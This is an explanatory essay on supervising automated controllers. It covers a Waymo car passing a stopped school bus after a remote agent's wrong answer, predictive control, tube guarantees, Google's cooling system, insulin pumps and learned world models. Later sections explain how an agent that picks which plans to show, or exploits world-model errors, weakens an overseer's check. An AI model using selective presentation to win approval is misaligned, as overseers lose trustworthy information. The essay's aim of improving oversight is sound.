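At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still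 out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

On these facts, the agent misjudged the present scene, and the question required no forecast. Delay doesn't seem to explain the answer either. The car had stopped for the bus before it asked, and the bus's arms were still out when the car passed. Unless the arms went in and came out again in between, the right answer was "yes" the whole time, and even a picture several seconds old would have supported it.

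The agent may still have had a poor view. A still image can capture a flashing light between flashes, and a stop arm can be hard to make out from some angles. Other cars were driving past the bus, which might have suggested that its signals were off. The question was also ambiguous, since "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. The NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen or the times of the question and answer.

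Waymo says that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so the records needed to settle the matter should exist. The most useful would be the images as the agent saw them, with the time the car captured each one, which investigators could compare with footage from the bus's own cameras. If the images dated from before the arms came out, delay would be to blame after all. If they were taken later and showed the arms clearly, the agent misread them, but if the arms were unclear, the camera or the display was at least partly at fault. The logs should also show when the answer reached the car, and how the car's software classified the signals before and after that.

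Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, and whether the agent held a US driving licence. The slow connection remains a possible explanation only in the narrow sense just described. The licence seems unlikely to matter much, because the office's complaint concerns Waymo's staff abroad, and this agent was in Michigan.

A forecast did play a part in earlier incidents, which Waymo explained in a filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 had changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour.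 The filing mentions no remote agents. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident. The failures would look the same to a bystander, because in each the car stops and then drives past the bus, but a better forecast of other vehicles would not have corrected the agent in Michigan.

Nothing published since then explains the agent's answer. The NTSB has added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety engineer Philip Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

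In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix may have been insufficient, so this doesn't implicate remote assistance. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

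### Can the car reject bad advice?

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest claim, writing that even if an agent's information were stale, the car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its system "can" reject suggestions. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and the published facts support this, because the car drove on after receiving advice that conflicted with reality.

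The companies' examples suggest why. Motional describes a car that refuses to move because there is an object in its path, and Waymo describes one that waits for a cyclist. In both cases, the car can detect the danger without help. Next to the school bus, the lane ahead may well have been clear. It was wrong to proceed because of the state of the lights and stop arms, which was what the car had asked about. A check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake, and a check of the signals would have relied on the same perception that had led to the question.

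That perception could still have been useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the probability of active signals at 90 percent, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

So even with a very reliable agent, there is about a one-in-six chance that passing the bus would be illegal, and the car should stay where it is. If the software had put the chance at 50 percent before asking, the same "No" would lower it to 2 percent. The right response to the agent depends heavily on how sure the software was beforehand. The question alone doesn't reveal that, since Waymo says its cars ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed. In Austin, the software may have had good evidence that the signals were active and let the agent's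 answer override it too easily, or it may have had very little evidence.

One failure also can't show how often the check fails. To find out, someone would have to count the wrong answers that cars received and how many of those the cars rejected.

### What the companies did not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help from remote staff. Waymo and May Mobility classed this as confidential, along with their internal policies and any incidents in which remote assistance had contributed to a crash or near miss. Tesla's published answers don't cover these questions or the one about delays. Motional gave a breakdown by type, in which unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. Because Motional gave no total, the breakdown doesn't show whether its cars need less help overall.

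Waymo lists the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but other figures it has published allow a rough estimate. With about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, there are some 43 vehicles for each agent. The ratio is little help in estimating how often the cars use an agent's advice. If all 70 agents did nothing but answer ten-second requests day and night, they could handle about 4.2 million a week. Waymo's cars drive just over four million miles a week, so the published figures are compatible with anything from almost no answers to about one per mile.

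The missing incident records matter more for judging whether answers are reliable. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which its remote staff had played a part. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with regulators, but such reports wouldn't cover a case like Austin, where nobody crashed. Waymo declined to describe such incidents in a letter dated 17 February 2026, five weeks after its agent answered "No" and two weeks before the NTSB made that answer public.

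## Why a predictive controller's path differs from the plan it shows

When a remote assistant approves a manoeuvre, the car's own software still has to work out the steering and braking. A common method for this kind of work is *model predictive control*, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then plans again from the new situation. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving among the method's uses. The computer always has a current plan, which a designer can easily put on a screen for an overseer to approve. But the machine will often follow a different path from the one shown, even if its model of the world is perfect.

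### Planning two steps and taking one

The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost up to the horizon.
3. Carry out the first action in that sequence.
4. Discard the rest and return to step 1.

Gammelli and colleagues explain that each plan by itself is open loop, but frequent replanning makes the machine behave as a closed-loop system. The alternative, working out the best action for every possible state in advance, quickly requires too much computation even for moderately sized systems.

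Suppose a cart stands on a track at position x, and its target is position 0. In each step the motor gives it a push u, so the next position is

x′ = x + u

The controller plans two pushes, u0 and u1, and minimises the cost

x0² + u0² + x1² + u1²

which penalises both distance from the target and effort. The cart starts at 8. The second push affects only the final position, x2, which doesn't appear in the cost, so the cheapest choice is u1 = 0. That leaves u0² + (8 + u0)², which is lowest at u0 = −4. The plan on the screen is therefore 8, 4, 4: the cart moves halfway to the target and stays there.

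The cart makes the first move and arrives at 4, exactly as the model predicted. The controller then solves the same problem from 4, where the best first push is −2, and again from 2, where it is −1. The cart's path is 8, 4, 2, 1, because at every step the controller pushes the cart half the remaining distance and never reaches the part of the plan where the cart stands still.

Suppose a colleague is working on the track at position 2, and the overseer approved the plan because it showed the cart stopping well short of them. The cart would reach the colleague on its second move, even with no fault in the model, sensor or motor.

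Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, calls the computed plans "predictions" and the actual path the "closed-loop solution". In one of his examples, a quantity doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it. The quantity has to stay between −2 and 2, and the controller minimizes only its effort. Holding the quantity near 0 takes the least effort in the long term, because it needs little correction there. Towards the end of each plan, however, the controller saves effort by switching off and letting the quantity drift, because nothing after the horizon counts. Every plan therefore ends at the limit of 2, while the real quantity settles near 0. An overseer who watched only the plans would think that the machine was always about to reach the edge of its permitted range.

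Designers can reduce this effect by adding a penalty for the state in which the plan ends. Ideally, it equals the total penalty for everything that happens afterwards. For the cart it is about 1.618 × x2², which changes the plan to 8, 3.06, 1.17, and with a perfect model the cart then follows the plan exactly. For most real machines nobody can calculate the right penalty, and Reiter and colleagues note that a penalty of zero is widely used. A longer horizon also helps. In Grüne's example, the quantity settles closer to 0 with a horizon of ten steps than with five, although the plans still end at 2.

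The difference also matters when people correct a machine. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) analyses corrections to a plan separately from corrections to the path that results from replanning. In the cart example, an overseer who sees the plan stop at 4 might ask for it to finish nearer the target. An engineer could do this by adding x2² to the cost, which would change the plan to 8, 3.2, 1.6. But the cart would have approached the target anyway as it replanned, so the main effect of the correction is a harder first push, 4.8 instead of 4, which the overseer didn't request.

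### Obeying the plan or serving its purpose

Now suppose a wind that isn't in the model pushes the cart by +1 at every step, so that x′ = x + u + 1.

| Case | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan shown | 8 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Replanning, no wind | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed plan, wind | 8 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Replanning, wind | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

If the cart carries out the approved pushes of −4 and then 0 exactly, it ends at 6 and is moving away from the target. If the controller replans, it measures the cart's position as 5 and pushes by −2.5 instead of 0. The overseer's own cost function, with the final position now included, gives 141 for the literal version and 123.5 for the replanned one, so replanning serves the plan's purpose better than following it literally.

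It is also unclear whether obeying the plan means repeating the approved pushes or aiming for the approved positions. A cart that aims for position 4 on its second move would push by −1, and the wind would keep it at 5. An overseer who approved "the plan" may never have considered which they meant.

The machine should not always serve the purpose, because the controller has that purpose only as a cost formula, which does not include the colleague at position 2. An overseer who wanted the cart near the target would welcome the change to a push of −2.5, but for one who approved the plan because the track was clear down to 4, the push takes the cart into a stretch they never checked.

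### When the model or the sensor is wrong

Engineers call the real machine or process the *plant*, and they call a difference between the plant and the model *plant mismatch*. Replanning works well when the mismatch is moderate. If the cart's motor is 20 percent weaker than the model assumes, the fixed plan gives 8, 4.8, 4.8 and replanning gives 8, 4.8, 2.9, 1.7. With replanning, the cart takes longer but still approaches the target.

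A large mismatch can make replanning worse than following the fixed plan. If the motor is five times as strong as in the model, the first push sends the cart to −12. Under the fixed plan, it stays there. A controller that replans pushes it too far each time, to 18 and then to −27. In this example, the swings grow whenever the motor is more than four times as strong as the model assumes.

A faulty sensor can be harder to notice than wind. Suppose there is no wind, but the cart's position sensor reads 2 too low. The screen shows 6, 3, 1.5, just as the model predicts, while the cart's true positions are 8, 5, 3.5, the same as with the wind. The wind produces a visible forecast error after one step, when the model predicts 4 and the sensor reads 5, but the faulty sensor produces none.

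*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. A predictive controller was changing the plant's output automatically when a key measurement read about 2.6 percent below the true value. The controller took the wrong actions, and the operators did not realize anything was wrong until an alarm went off. They switched to manual control but were slow, and the plant passed the second safety threshold, at which production has to stop. The disruption lasted six hours and affected steel production downstream.

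The operators' difficulty is understandable. An operator has to complete a five percent change of output within 20 minutes, which typically takes 80 to 100 actions. The controller normally did this work for them, so they had to take over a demanding task when it had already gone wrong.

### Approving a corridor instead of a line

*Tube control* lets an overseer approve a predictive controller's behaviour without knowing its exact path. The method calculates how far disturbances can push the machine from an undisturbed path and shows the overseer the whole corridor, or tube, in which the machine may travel.

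For the cart, let z be the undisturbed path under replanning: 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. Let e be the real cart's distance from it, so e = x − z, and let w be the disturbance in a given step. The controller pushes by half the cart's position, so x′ = 0.5x + w and z′ = 0.5z. Subtracting one from the other gives

e′ = 0.5e + w

Each step halves the old error and adds a new disturbance. If the error is at most 2 and the disturbance at most 1, the next error is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The same holds at every later step, so the cart stays within 2 of the undisturbed path.

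The corridor is narrower at first because the cart starts with no error. The error is at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. After two steps the cart can be anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5. An overseer who sees this corridor can tell that it includes the colleague at position 2, which the displayed plan did not show. The overseer can then refuse, or ask for a limit that keeps the cart away from the colleague.

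The width of the corridor depends on how quickly the controller corrects errors. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a similar recursion for a two-wheeled balancing robot, with a factor of 0.815 in place of the cart's 0.5. The limit on the robot's error eventually grows to 5.4 times its value after the first step, compared with twice for the cart. If the cart made no corrections, the recursion would be e′ = e + w, and a steady wind could carry the cart any distance from the plan. A corridor of fixed width is therefore possible only if the controller is free to depart from the planned pushes.

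The guarantee holds only if w stays within its limit. If the wind stays at 1.5, the error goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 2.6, and approaches 3. The first gust exceeds the limit but leaves the cart inside the corridor, and the second pushes it out. A monitor that checks only whether the cart is inside the corridor would therefore raise the alarm one step late. Comparing each measured position with the predicted one would reveal the excessive gust immediately, provided the sensor works.

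In this example, raising the disturbance limit by 50 percent widens the corridor by 50 percent. *LiFT-MPC* (2026) proves a similar result for controllers with an imperfect preview of future costs. The error shrinks quickly towards a tube whose radius is proportional to the largest mismatch.

### The general condition and tighter limits

Real machines have several quantities to control at once, such as position, speed and temperature. The error e is then a list of numbers, and matrices replace the 0.5. A describes how the state develops by itself, B how the controls affect it, and K how the controller responds to an error:

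e′ = (A + BK)e + w

Let W be the set of all disturbances that the designers allow for. A set E of errors is safe if, whatever error in E the machine starts with and whatever disturbance in W occurs, the next error is also in E. In symbols,

(A + BK)E ⊕ W ⊆ E

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. For the cart, E runs from −2 to 2. Halving it gives −1 to 1, and adding disturbances from −1 to 1 gives −2 to 2 again, so the condition holds exactly.

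An overseer learns more from such a guarantee than from a simulated run. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers a whole set of starting points and every permitted sequence of disturbances. A simulation shows only what happens under the disturbances someone chose to simulate.

The controller can use the corridor to respect a limit in spite of disturbances. In *constraint tightening*, it plans with stricter limits than the real ones and so leaves room for the error. If the cart has to stay between −3 and 10 and the error can reach 2, the plan has to stay between −1 and 8. The motor needs spare strength too. Correcting an error of 2 takes a push of up to 1, so a motor that can push by 5 may plan to push by at most 4. Leister and Koeln (2024), in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear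 discrete-time systems*, write the stricter limits as a subtraction of sets. For limits on the state alone, it comes to

planned states ∈ X ⊖ E

where X is the set of permitted states and X ⊖ E contains every state that stays in X whatever error in E is added to it.

The guarantee is false if the assumed bound on the wind is too low, so a designer could protect the cart by assuming very strong winds. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) confirms that overestimating the disturbance gives a valid but more conservative guarantee. But assuming gusts of up to 1.5 restricts the cart's plans to between 0 and 7, and assuming gusts above 3.25 leaves it with no permitted plan.

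Error in the controller's model uses up part of the same allowance. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) converts a bound on model error into a disturbance bound that increases with the strength of the control action. If the cart's motor is 20 percent weak, for example, the shortfall grows with the commanded push. At a push of 5 the shortfall is 1, which uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for wind. Some designers replace the absolute bound with one that holds only with a stated probability.

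An overseer should also ask whether a controller can break its limits. Sometimes no plan satisfies all the limits, and a strict controller then cannot produce one. Reiter and colleagues report that practical controllers therefore often penalize breaking a limit instead of forbidding it. The balancing robot's controller does this, with a penalty weight of 10,000. If the penalty is high enough, the controller breaks a limit only when no plan satisfies them all. Leister and Koeln instead provide a fallback for steps at which the computer finds no adequate plan.

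The computer may also run out of time before it finds the best plan. Satellites need processors that withstand radiation, and these are slow. In *Time-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking*, Behrendt, Hale and colleagues (2025) stop the calculation after a limited number of rounds and use the best plan found so far. In simulations on a satellite processor, the spacecraft still docked, but it used more energy than an optimal approach would. An earlier team with slow processors computed the whole manoeuvre beforehand and ran it open loop. That makes the path easier to approve, but gives up the corrections that keep the spacecraft in a corridor.

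### From recommendations to direct control in Google's data centres

Within two years, Google went from approving individual actions in its data centres to approving a range. Google's *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to recommend settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended actions would stay within operating limits. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. In a live test, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

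Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators prompted the change. They found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the savings were possible without it. In the new system, a computer in the cloud takes a reading of the cooling system every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions, chooses the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits, and sends it to the data centre. Gamble and Gao don't call this model predictive control, and they describe a choice among combinations of actions rather than a plan of many steps, but the cycle of measuring, predicting, acting and measuring again is the same.

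A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and having to approve each one would probably cause approval fatigue. Instead, the operators set limits, and the system checks every action against them before sending it. The data centre's local control system then checks the action against its own limits.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including these two layers of checks. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the low-confidence ones. It monitors itself for violations of the limits and switches smoothly to a neutral state if one occurs. The cloud computer and the equipment stay in constant communication. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional rules then run the cooling.

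Google reported that energy savings under direct AI control rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. The earlier figure of 40 percent came from a test at one site, whereas the 30 percent is an average for a system run within deliberately narrow limits, so the difference doesn't show that people did better than the machine. Gamble and Gao planned to widen those limits as the technology matured.

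The system also did things the operators had not foreseen. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was surprised when it used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. The action was inside the approved limits, so nobody had to approve it separately. This is the benefit of approving a range, but the limits have to be right even for actions the operators have not imagined. The two layers of checks would help if a command were outside the limits, but they may not help with a false sensor reading like the one in Nanjing if both layers use the same sensor.

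### Insulin pumps and the meals nobody announces

Automated insulin delivery shows what happens when a disturbance is larger than a controller can handle. People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In the systems that *Closed-loop therapy* (2025) reviews, a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm, often a predictive controller, adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump every 5 to 10 minutes. Users can change the glucose target but don't approve each adjustment. They have to tell the system about meals, and most systems also need an estimate of the carbohydrates.

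A meal raises glucose quickly, while insulin from a pump takes effect slowly, so it helps to announce meals to the controller. Leister and Koeln divide each disturbance into a part that the controller knows in advance and an unknown remainder. An announcement helps because only the remainder widens the corridor. If someone tells the cart's controller about the steady wind of +1, its first push is −4.5 instead of −4. The cart's path becomes 8, 4.5, 2.75 and settles at 1 instead of 2.

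*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) compared announced and unannounced meals in 20 adolescents, who ate breakfasts with about 30 grams of carbohydrate at home. Each participant tried both conditions in random order. Half used a predictive controller, which forecasts up to half an hour ahead, and half used a system that reacts to current and past readings.

| Average result | Announced | Unannounced |
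|---|---|---|
| Rise in glucose after 2 hours | 30.9 mg/dL | 71.5 mg/dL |
| Highest glucose level | 182 mg/dL | 226 mg/dL |
| Time in target range over 4 hours | 82.9% | 66.8% |
| Time below target range over 4 hours | 2.5% | 0.4% |

After four hours, glucose was back near its starting level either way. Without announcements, the predictive system did worse than the reactive one, with an average two-hour rise of 87 mg/dL compared with 56. This doesn't show that forecasting is a disadvantage, because participants were already using their systems rather than being randomly assigned to them, and the two groups had different glucose sensors. The predictive system also gives only 60 percent of a calculated correction dose, at most once an hour, while the reactive system can correct every five minutes. These cautious dosing limits may explain the whole difference.

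Larger meals are harder to control. In *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave adults a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and no mealtime dose, leaving insulin delivery to a predictive controller. Over the next four hours, the 17 people with usable data spent an average of only 18.9 percent of the time in the target range with standard insulin and 23.4 percent with a faster insulin, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't test announced meals, so it can't show how much announcing the meal would have helped.

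A late response can also make glucose fall too low. In a stress test in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, an unannounced 90-gram meal reduced time in range from 77.6 to 63.8 percent and raised the time with glucose too low from 3.8 to 6.9 percent. A likely reason is that the extra insulin was still working after the meal's effect had passed. Lo Presti and colleagues found less time below range after unannounced meals, but their meals were a third the size.

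Software can try to detect a meal from the glucose readings. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies, many of them simulations, and found that detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. The median method found 88 percent of meals, and 7 percent of its detections were false. After a false detection, the system may deliver insulin for food that nobody has eaten.

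Over whole days the loss can be much smaller. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a 12-week trial in which adults who stopped announcing meals spent 66 percent of the time in range, compared with 69 percent for those who continued. These figures include nights and the hours between meals. The system used an open-source algorithm that gives frequent small doses and has settings for unannounced meals. As of January 2026, no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) draws on a trial of a predictive system designed for such use. That system still lets users turn the intensity of its dosing up or down.

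### What an overseer can approve

When a controller replans, the path it displays is a poor thing to approve. The overseer can approve the objective instead, but needs to see what behavior it produces. For the cart, the overseer should see the path it follows, 8, 4, 2, 1, or better still the corridor around that path, rather than the displayed plan, 8, 4, 4. Anything that matters to the overseer but isn't in the objective, such as the colleague on the track, has to be included in the constraints. The overseer also needs to know which constraints the controller can break by accepting a penalty.

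The disturbance bound is easier to overlook because it is a claim about the world. An overseer can require the cart to stay above −3 but can't require the wind to stay below 1. Approving the bound means accepting someone's evidence for it, and a stronger gust removes the basis for that approval. With insulin, the user helps keep the bound true by announcing meals. A user who forgets changes the conditions they approved, and the system may take half an hour to detect the meal.

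An approval therefore also needs a fallback that works when the other assumptions have failed. Google's system can hand over to conventional rules that can already run the cooling. In Nanjing, the fallback was a group of people who had to recognise the problem and then quickly perform dozens of actions, so the safeguard depended on their training as well as on the switch that turned the controller off. For the cart, a complete approval might read: "Move towards 0 at the lowest cost and stay between −3 and 10. If a push exceeds 1, brake and ask me again." This approval doesn't mention a path, and it is worth giving only if the brakes can stop the cart from anywhere in the corridor.

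## Planning with learned world models

A cart's controller can predict the cart's next position because an engineer wrote down how a push moves it. Nobody can write such a rule for a cluttered kitchen counter or a shopping website, so developers instead train a program, called a *learned world model*, on records of what followed each action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model gives probabilities for the next state and observation, and for a reward that measures progress towards a goal. A machine can use the model to predict the results of many plans and propose the one with the best predicted result. An overseer who approves that plan relies on a forecast that nobody derived from known laws, and the machine picked the plan because this forecast looked good.

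### From candidate plans to a choice

Most systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Propose several candidate actions or plans.
2. Feed each candidate into the world model, which returns a rollout.
3. Score each rollout against the goal.
4. Carry out the candidate with the best score, or ask an overseer to approve it.

For robots, the rollout is often a video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's video generator Veo 2 adapted to a two-armed robot. The model takes the current pictures from four cameras and a sequence of arm positions, and generates what the cameras should see next. Other models predict a *latent state*, a compressed list of numbers that stands for the scene. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that video preserves more detail but is harder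 to predict, because the frames must be physically plausible and consistent with one another. An overseer can watch a video directly, but needs another program to turn a latent state into a picture, and that program may add mistakes.

For software agents, the state may be a web page, a screen or the files in a folder. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), an agent proposes five actions in a desktop program. One model describes in words how each action would change the screen, another draws the resulting screen, and the agent picks the action whose predicted screen fits the task best. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked only with text in *From Word to World*, training language models to predict an environment's reply to each action, such as the next page of a simulated online shop.

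A learned model can't supply facts that are missing from its input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelWorld*, had an agent explore scenes to answer questions about them. They let it try out its moves in an exact simulator because a learned model would have had to guess the information the agent was looking for. If a video generator draws an empty road behind a van, or a robot's forecast shows the contents of a closed drawer, the hidden part is only a plausible guess.

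### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose the true state is s and the model's prediction of it is ŝ, so the error is e = |ŝ − s|. Let f be the rule by which the world produces the next state under the planned action, and let f̂ be the model's version of that rule. The error after the next step is

|f̂(ŝ) − f(s)| ≤ |f̂(ŝ) − f(ŝ)| + |f(ŝ) − f(s)|

On the right, |f̂(ŝ) − f(ŝ)| is the model's new mistake. Suppose it never exceeds ε. The remaining term is the old mistake, which the world itself carries forward. Suppose one step multiplies it by at most L. Then

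e′ ≤ Le + ε

The cart's corridor followed the same rule with L = 0.5, because its controller kept measuring the position and correcting it. A rollout contains no measurements, so L depends on whether small differences shrink or grow as the world evolves. Two balls released at slightly different points in a bowl come to rest at the same place, so L is below 1. When a pencil is standing on its tip, a tiny difference determines which way it falls, so L is well above 1.

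A rollout that starts from an exact observation has no error at first. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH if L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows.

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

A model that is wrong by one centimetre per step could be off by 20 centimetres after 20 steps when L is 1, and by almost 1.9 metres when L is 1.2.

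Real errors are often much smaller than the bound, because it assumes every mistake points the same way. If 20 mistakes of about 0.01 point randomly in either direction and L = 1, they typically add up to 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045, instead of 0.2. The bound also applies the highest growth factor at every step, though a robot arm may spend only a moment at the edge of a shelf, where a small difference decides whether a cup falls.

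An engineer can also underestimate the error by measuring ε on ordinary test data. The inequality requires ε to hold at the predicted state ŝ, but a drifting rollout may reach states unlike anything in the training data, where the model makes larger mistakes.

Web pages have no natural distance between them, so Li and colleagues counted exact matches. Their best model predicted the shop's next page exactly 79 percent of the time. If a task took ten steps and the mistakes were independent, only about one rollout in ten would be right throughout. Many plans worked despite these mistakes. Seven agents completed an average of 30.2 percent of the shopping tasks when they acted in the shop itself, and 20.1 percent when they chose their actions inside the world model and the researchers replayed those actions in the shop. A wrong product description presumably doesn't matter if the right button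 to press stays the same. In three environments with simpler rules, such as a text-based household, replayed plans did 91 to 96 percent as well as direct action.

In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models of phone interfaces over several steps and found that the models often produced usable-looking screens but lost information the task depended on. An overseer who checks whether each predicted screen looks plausible could easily miss that an item chosen three screens earlier is no longer in the basket.

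### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose an agent scores 100 equally good plans, and each score contains an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No individual score is biased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is too high by about 2.5 on average.

For example, if every plan has a 70 percent chance of success and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the chosen plan will appear to have about an 82.5 percent chance. The overseer sees only that plan, so the forecast they see is 12.5 points too high on average, even though the agent's forecasts across all plans are right on average. The expected overestimate grows slowly as the agent compares more plans, from 0.6 standard deviations for two plans to 1.5 for ten and 3.2 for a thousand.

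Choosing the plan with the best forecast still helps when the plans differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the forecast errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and its forecast is too high by the same amount. The overseer gets a good plan, but one that falls well short of its forecast.

The overseer's check also weakens when the agent selects which proposals to show. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the forecast made 20 percent of the bad ones look acceptable, so the overseer approved 20 of the 100 bad proposals. Now suppose the agent has five candidates each time, with independent forecast errors, and shows the overseer one that looks acceptable if there is one. In the 100 bad cases, all five candidates are bad. At least one looks acceptable with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so the overseer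 approves about 67 bad proposals. In the 900 good cases, nearly every proposal now passes. The model is as accurate as before, but the share of approved proposals that are bad rises from 2.3 to about 7 percent.

In practice, similar plans share many of their errors. If the model treats a wet floor as dry, it overrates every plan that crosses the floor by the same amount, so choosing among those plans adds little further bias. But it doesn't overrate plans that avoid the floor, so the search favours plans that cross it. Engineers call this *model exploitation*. Similarly, if a model wrongly lets a gripper pass through the rim of a cup, plans that use this shortcut will look the fastest, and a thorough search will find them.

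### Predicted and real success in robots

Researchers studied both problems before video models became common. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert et al., 2022) found that the system's dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range prediction errors more than the choice of training data or model did. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) trained controllers on short rollouts that started from recorded real states. For a simulated hopping robot, predicted and actual performance were closely correlated, which suggests that short rollouts left the controller few model errors to exploit.

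Researchers have more recently tested whether a world model can predict how often a robot will succeed. Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a robot's control program on five tasks. Their whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. People watched eight-second predicted videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The model ranked the programs accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

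Other models are too optimistic. Both of the models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though the real figures rest on only five attempts per task and program. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of the optimism to invented completions, in which the gripper misses the object and the video shows the task succeeding anyway. For the existing models in that study, the fitted relation was

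predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A program that succeeds 10 percent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would appear to succeed 91 percent of the time. The overestimate is largest for the programs an overseer most needs to reject. More training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

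*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found the closest agreement between predicted and real success, with a correlation of 0.983 for six control programs over 540 evaluations. The world model received the starting picture and the sequence of actions each program had produced. If those sequences came from real attempts, they contained hints about the outcome, since a second grasp shows that the first one failed.

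Success is harder to predict in a closed loop, where the control program chooses each action from the frames the model has just generated. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 in tests of this kind. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes another closed-loop test, in which some models reversed the real ranking of two control programs.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) both conclude that world models can help developers choose between control programs. World models are less useful for approving a single plan. If every predicted success rate were 20 points too high, the predicted rates would still correlate perfectly with the actual ones. A model can also predict the correct success rate while being wrong about every attempt, for example by predicting success in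 five of ten attempts when only the other five succeed.

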